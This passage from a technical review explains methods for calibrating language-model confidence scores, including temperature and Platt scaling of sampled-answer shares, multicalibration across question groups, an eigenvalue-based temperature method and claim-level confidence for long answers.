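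Applying a temperature T to the shares means raising each group's share to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With two groups, this is equivalent to Platt scaling of the log-odds without an offset. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) point out this equivalence for any yes-or-no outcome.

Binning needs the most labels because it estimates every value separately. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, prove a bound for it. If there are N labelled answers and at least b in each bin, then with probability 1 − α every corrected value is within

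√(ln(2N / (bα)) / (2(b − 1)))

of the true accuracy. With 1,000 labelled answers and α = 0.05, bins of 50 guarantee an error of at most 0.26, and bins of 300 about 0.09. The bound covers the worst case over all bins and all distributions. The standard error of a single bin of 50 is at most 0.07.

### When all ten answers agree

The bottom row of the table matters most because instruct models often give the same answer ten times. That answer's group then has a share of 1.0, and every other group has a share of zero. No temperature applied to the shares can lower the 1.0, because zero raised to the power 1/T is still zero.

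Fitting such a temperature by log-loss fails because the unanimous answer is wrong on 30 of the 200 questions. On those questions the wrong answer has a share of 1, which leaves a probability of zero for what actually happened and makes the loss infinite at every T. The user could cap the share just below 1, but the fitted temperature would then depend on the cap. Lowering 0.99 to 0.85 takes a temperature of 2.6, while lowering 0.999 takes 4.0. Platt scaling has the same problem if its input is the log-odds of the share, which are infinite at a share of 1. It works with the share itself as input, and binning and isotonic regression also work.

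A higher token temperature instead makes unanimity less common, because the model samples other answers more often. If a model gives its top meaning a probability of 0.98, all ten samples agree on it 82 per cent of the time. If a higher temperature lowers that probability to 0.85, they agree only 20 per cent of the time.

Raising the sampling temperature can recover information that a correction after sampling cannot. Suppose the model is right on 95 per cent of one half of the 200 unanimous questions and 75 per cent of the other. Isotonic regression gives all of them a confidence of 0.85, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish the halves. If new samples at a higher temperature separated the halves perfectly, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.75, AUROC among these questions would rise from 0.5 to 0.70, and the average squared error would fall from 0.128 to 0.118. But this only works if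 the model gives some probability to other answers on the harder half, which it may not do if it has learned a misconception.

### Ranking, answers and cost

A strictly increasing correction never changes AUROC. If g is strictly increasing, then g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, and equal shares stay equal, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer contributes the same amount to AUROC as before. In the example above, AUROC is 0.738 before and after Platt scaling.

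Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties. Merging the shares of 0.6 and 0.8 raises AUROC to 0.742 on the labelled questions, where answers with a share of 0.6 were correct more often than those with 0.8. If answers with a share of 0.8 are correct more often on new questions, merging the two lowers AUROC there. Applying a temperature to the shares can also reorder questions that have three or more groups, as it can in any multiclass classifier.

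Published results don't always follow this rule. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) state that Platt and temperature scaling preserve the ranking, but report that temperature scaling raised GPT-4's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.833 to 0.916. Rescaling a single score cannot change its AUROC, so something else must have differed between the two results, such as the test examples.

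Changing the token temperature can change both AUROC and the answers. Correcting the share leaves every answer unchanged, and refitting the correction takes a fraction of a second. A user could combine the two approaches by choosing the token temperature that gives the best accuracy and ranking, then correcting the remaining miscalibration with isotonic regression. The temperature would then not have to be chosen for calibration as well.

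### Different corrections for different questions

Liu and Wu directly tested correcting the agreement between samples without changing the samples. Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct wrote biographies of 8,541 people, and a language model split each biography into separate claims. A claim's score was the share of further biographies of the same person that also contained it. For Llama, Platt scaling reduced the root-mean-square gap between score and accuracy from 57 percentage points to 1.5 points.

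That average hid large errors for some groups of people, defined by attributes such as sex. In the worst of 77 groups, the gap after Platt scaling was still 24 points. A correction that depends only on the score can't avoid this, because it adjusts every score of 0.8 by the same amount, whatever the question is about. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports that commercially available models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction fitted to a mix of the two could be wrong for both.

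A confidence score can be too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals but calibrated over the two together. Multicalibration addresses this with a stricter requirement. For every group in a chosen list and every value p, a fraction p of the answers in that group with confidence p must be right. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example above, applies this requirement to language models.

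Groups may overlap, since a question can be both about mathematics and at secondary-school level, so fitting each group separately could leave one answer with two different confidences. The standard algorithm makes one correction at a time:

1. It rounds all the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each combination of group and score, it computes the squared gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers.
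3. It shifts the scores in the worst combination to match their accuracy.
4. It repeats this until every weighted gap is small enough.

Each shift lowers the average squared error, so the process must end. A simpler method is Platt scaling with an added offset for each group. Liu and Wu tested both methods.

| Correction of Llama's agreement scores | Typical gap, all claims | Typical gap, worst group |
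|---|---|---|
| None | 57 points | 65 points |
| Binning | 9 points | 28 points |
| Platt scaling | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| Binning, group by group | 2 points | 12 points |
| Platt scaling with group offsets | 1 point | 8 points |

The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, but chance can't explain most of the 24-point gap, because the same groups have a much smaller gap once the correction includes them.

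The algorithm overfits easily. Detommaso and colleagues started from the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. On all six data sets, the group-by-group algorithm had a higher average squared error than plain binning. They fixed this by correcting larger sets of answers at a time and stopping when the error on separate validation data no longer fell. The improved version beat a Platt-like correction that didn't use groups, but by at most 0.004 on any data set.

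Manggala and colleagues sort questions and answers into non-overlapping groups with similar embeddings and fit a Platt curve for each group. When a group has little data, its curve's parameters stay close to the overall average. They then bin the corrected confidences. For the confidences Mistral gave in its responses on MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups was 0.64 before correction, 0.26 after ordinary Platt scaling and 0.15 with their method.

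Answers can also be grouped by how the model reached them. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a language model to answer questions about Qwen3-8B's chain-of-thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. In one example, a predictor already calibrated by topic gave a set of computer-security answers an average confidence of 76 per cent, and 75 per cent were right. But where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50 per cent were right, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. The example covers fewer than 100 answers, but grouping answers this way improved results on all four data sets.

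| Average squared error | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain binning accounts for 65 to 86 per cent of the total improvement. The groups add the rest by supplying information that the score lacks. This information could also help to separate questions where all ten samples agree. But the groups need more labelled data of the kind the model will face in use. A predictor fitted on trivia may fail on politics, although Fedorova and colleagues found that corrections based on reasoning carried over fairly well between data sets.

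### A temperature on eigenvalues

The eigenvalue method of Gruber and colleagues also corrects confidence after sampling, but without sorting answers into groups. Each answer a has an embedding e(a) of length 1, and the method averages the products of these vectors with themselves:

D = average of e(a)e(a)ᵀ over the sampled answers

The result is a density matrix, an object from quantum mechanics. Its eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so Gruber and colleagues treat them as probabilities of underlying meanings. If all the answers have the same vector, the top eigenvalue is 1. If ten answers have vectors at right angles to one another, ten eigenvalues are 0.1 each.

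Between these extremes, similar answers count as partly agreeing. If a model gives two answers equally often and their vectors have cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. For c = 0.6, they are 0.8 and 0.2, whereas putting the answers in separate groups would give each a share of 0.5.

The temperature changes the eigenvalues as it would change shares and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Gruber and colleagues fit the temperature by minimising a matrix version of log-loss, −yᵀ(log D)y, where y is the embedding of the reference answer. When y lies exactly along one eigenvector, this loss is the negative logarithm of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

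Their guarantee concerns matrix calibration, which means that among questions with the same matrix D, the average of yyᵀ equals D. They prove that if a correction never maps two different matrices to the same one, it changes the expected loss and the calibration error by the same amount. Temperature scaling meets this condition, so the temperature that minimises expected loss also minimises calibration error. The remaining error may still be large, and an eigenvalue of 0.8 need not correspond to an 80 per cent chance of being right.

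A temperature was fitted on 300 questions for each of three models (Phi 4, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick) on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and all six temperatures were above 1. The top eigenvalue's AUROC for detecting correct answers rose in five of the six cases. The largest rise was for Phi 4 on Natural Questions, from 0.742 to 0.794.

For Phi 4 Mini on TriviaQA, the eigenvalue method lowered the calibration error of the top eigenvalue from 0.36 to 0.21. Choosing a sampling temperature by Lamb and colleagues' method lowered it only to 0.30. The comparison favours the eigenvalue method because the sampling temperature was chosen to best match confidence to correctness, which is a different target.

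The calibration error is also hard to measure. Suppose a model is certain and right about "Paris" on one question and "Rome" on another, and the vectors for the two answers are at right angles. Both top eigenvalues are 1, but the average of the two reference matrices has a top eigenvalue of only 0.5, so the model looks overconfident. Gruber and colleagues reduce this effect by comparing only questions with similar matrices, in 40 clusters. With about 1,700 test questions, each cluster holds around 42, many of which probably have different answers. Some of the remaining 0.21 may therefore come from how the error is measured. The fitted temperatures are better evidence of overconfidence because they don't depend on the clusters.

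Wording still affects the confidence more than it should. Ten word-for-word identical answers have a top eigenvalue of 1, which stays at 1 at any temperature. For ten paraphrases of the same answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between each pair, the top eigenvalue is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01 each. At T = 2 the top eigenvalue falls to 0.51, although all ten answers mean the same thing.

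Something similar seems to happen in one of Gruber and colleagues' examples. Phi 4 Mini gave 12 wrong and 8 right answers to a question about Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood, and these answers were similar enough that the top eigenvalue was 0.81. A temperature of 2.51 lowered it to 0.29. If only two eigenvalues had been non-zero, it would have fallen only to 0.64 at that temperature. Much of the drop therefore came from the remaining, smaller eigenvalues, which probably reflect differences in wording.

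### Long answers and partly correct ones

So far, each answer has been either right or wrong. A biography with ten claims is usually partly right, so the user has to decide what its confidence should refer to. Suppose each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true. On average, 90 per cent of the claims are true, but the chance that all ten are true is only 35 per cent if the errors are independent. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore calibrated as the expected share of true claims, but badly overconfident as the probability that the whole biography is true.

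*LoVeC* (2025) describes confidence for single sentences and for whole passages, and matches it to factuality scores that a verifier model assigns using evidence. If these scores can be fractional, a confidence of 0.5 may mean that a passage is half right or that it has a 50% chance of being entirely right. Either kind of confidence can be calibrated, but a reader would use them differently.

Scoring each claim separately avoids this ambiguity and shows the reader which parts to check. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model itself outputs a confidence for every claim, and training aligns these confidences with correctness. Abbasli and colleagues instead correct the scores afterwards. They use a language model to split the reply into claims of at most 15 words. They score each claim by combining how often it recurs in other samples with a separate check of the claim, then adjust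 the score with Platt or temperature scaling.

Correcting the confidence in a meaning directly gives mixed results. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, it gave an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole replies. But its average squared error was higher, at 0.208 against 0.165, and its AUROC was lower, at 0.623 against 0.765, so the better-calibrated scores were less useful for identifying mistakes. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, ECE was 0.200, worse than the 0.046 of the uncorrected replies. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412, because the model repeated false claims consistently and approved them when checking. A method that cross-examines the model for contradictions reached an ECE of 0.112 there.

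For users who need the whole text to be right, Liu and Wu use conformal prediction, which removes doubtful claims until the rest are probably all true. For each labelled biography, they find the lowest score threshold above which every claim is true. They then set the threshold for new biographies at about the 90th percentile of these thresholds, so that nine out of ten shortened biographies should be free of errors. The error rate over all biographies almost exactly matched its target, but within groups of people it missed by up to 10 percentage points on average. Setting thresholds by group reduced this gap.

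Short questions can raise the same problem when they have several right answers. Asked to name a Nordic capital, a model might name each of the five equally often. Every answer is right, but the largest share is about 0.2 with many samples. Isotonic regression on the largest share alone can't solve this, because a share of 0.2 on another question may mean that the model is guessing. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 methods and found that confidence fell as the number of right answers grew, while accuracy rose. They propose adding up the confidence of several likely answers.
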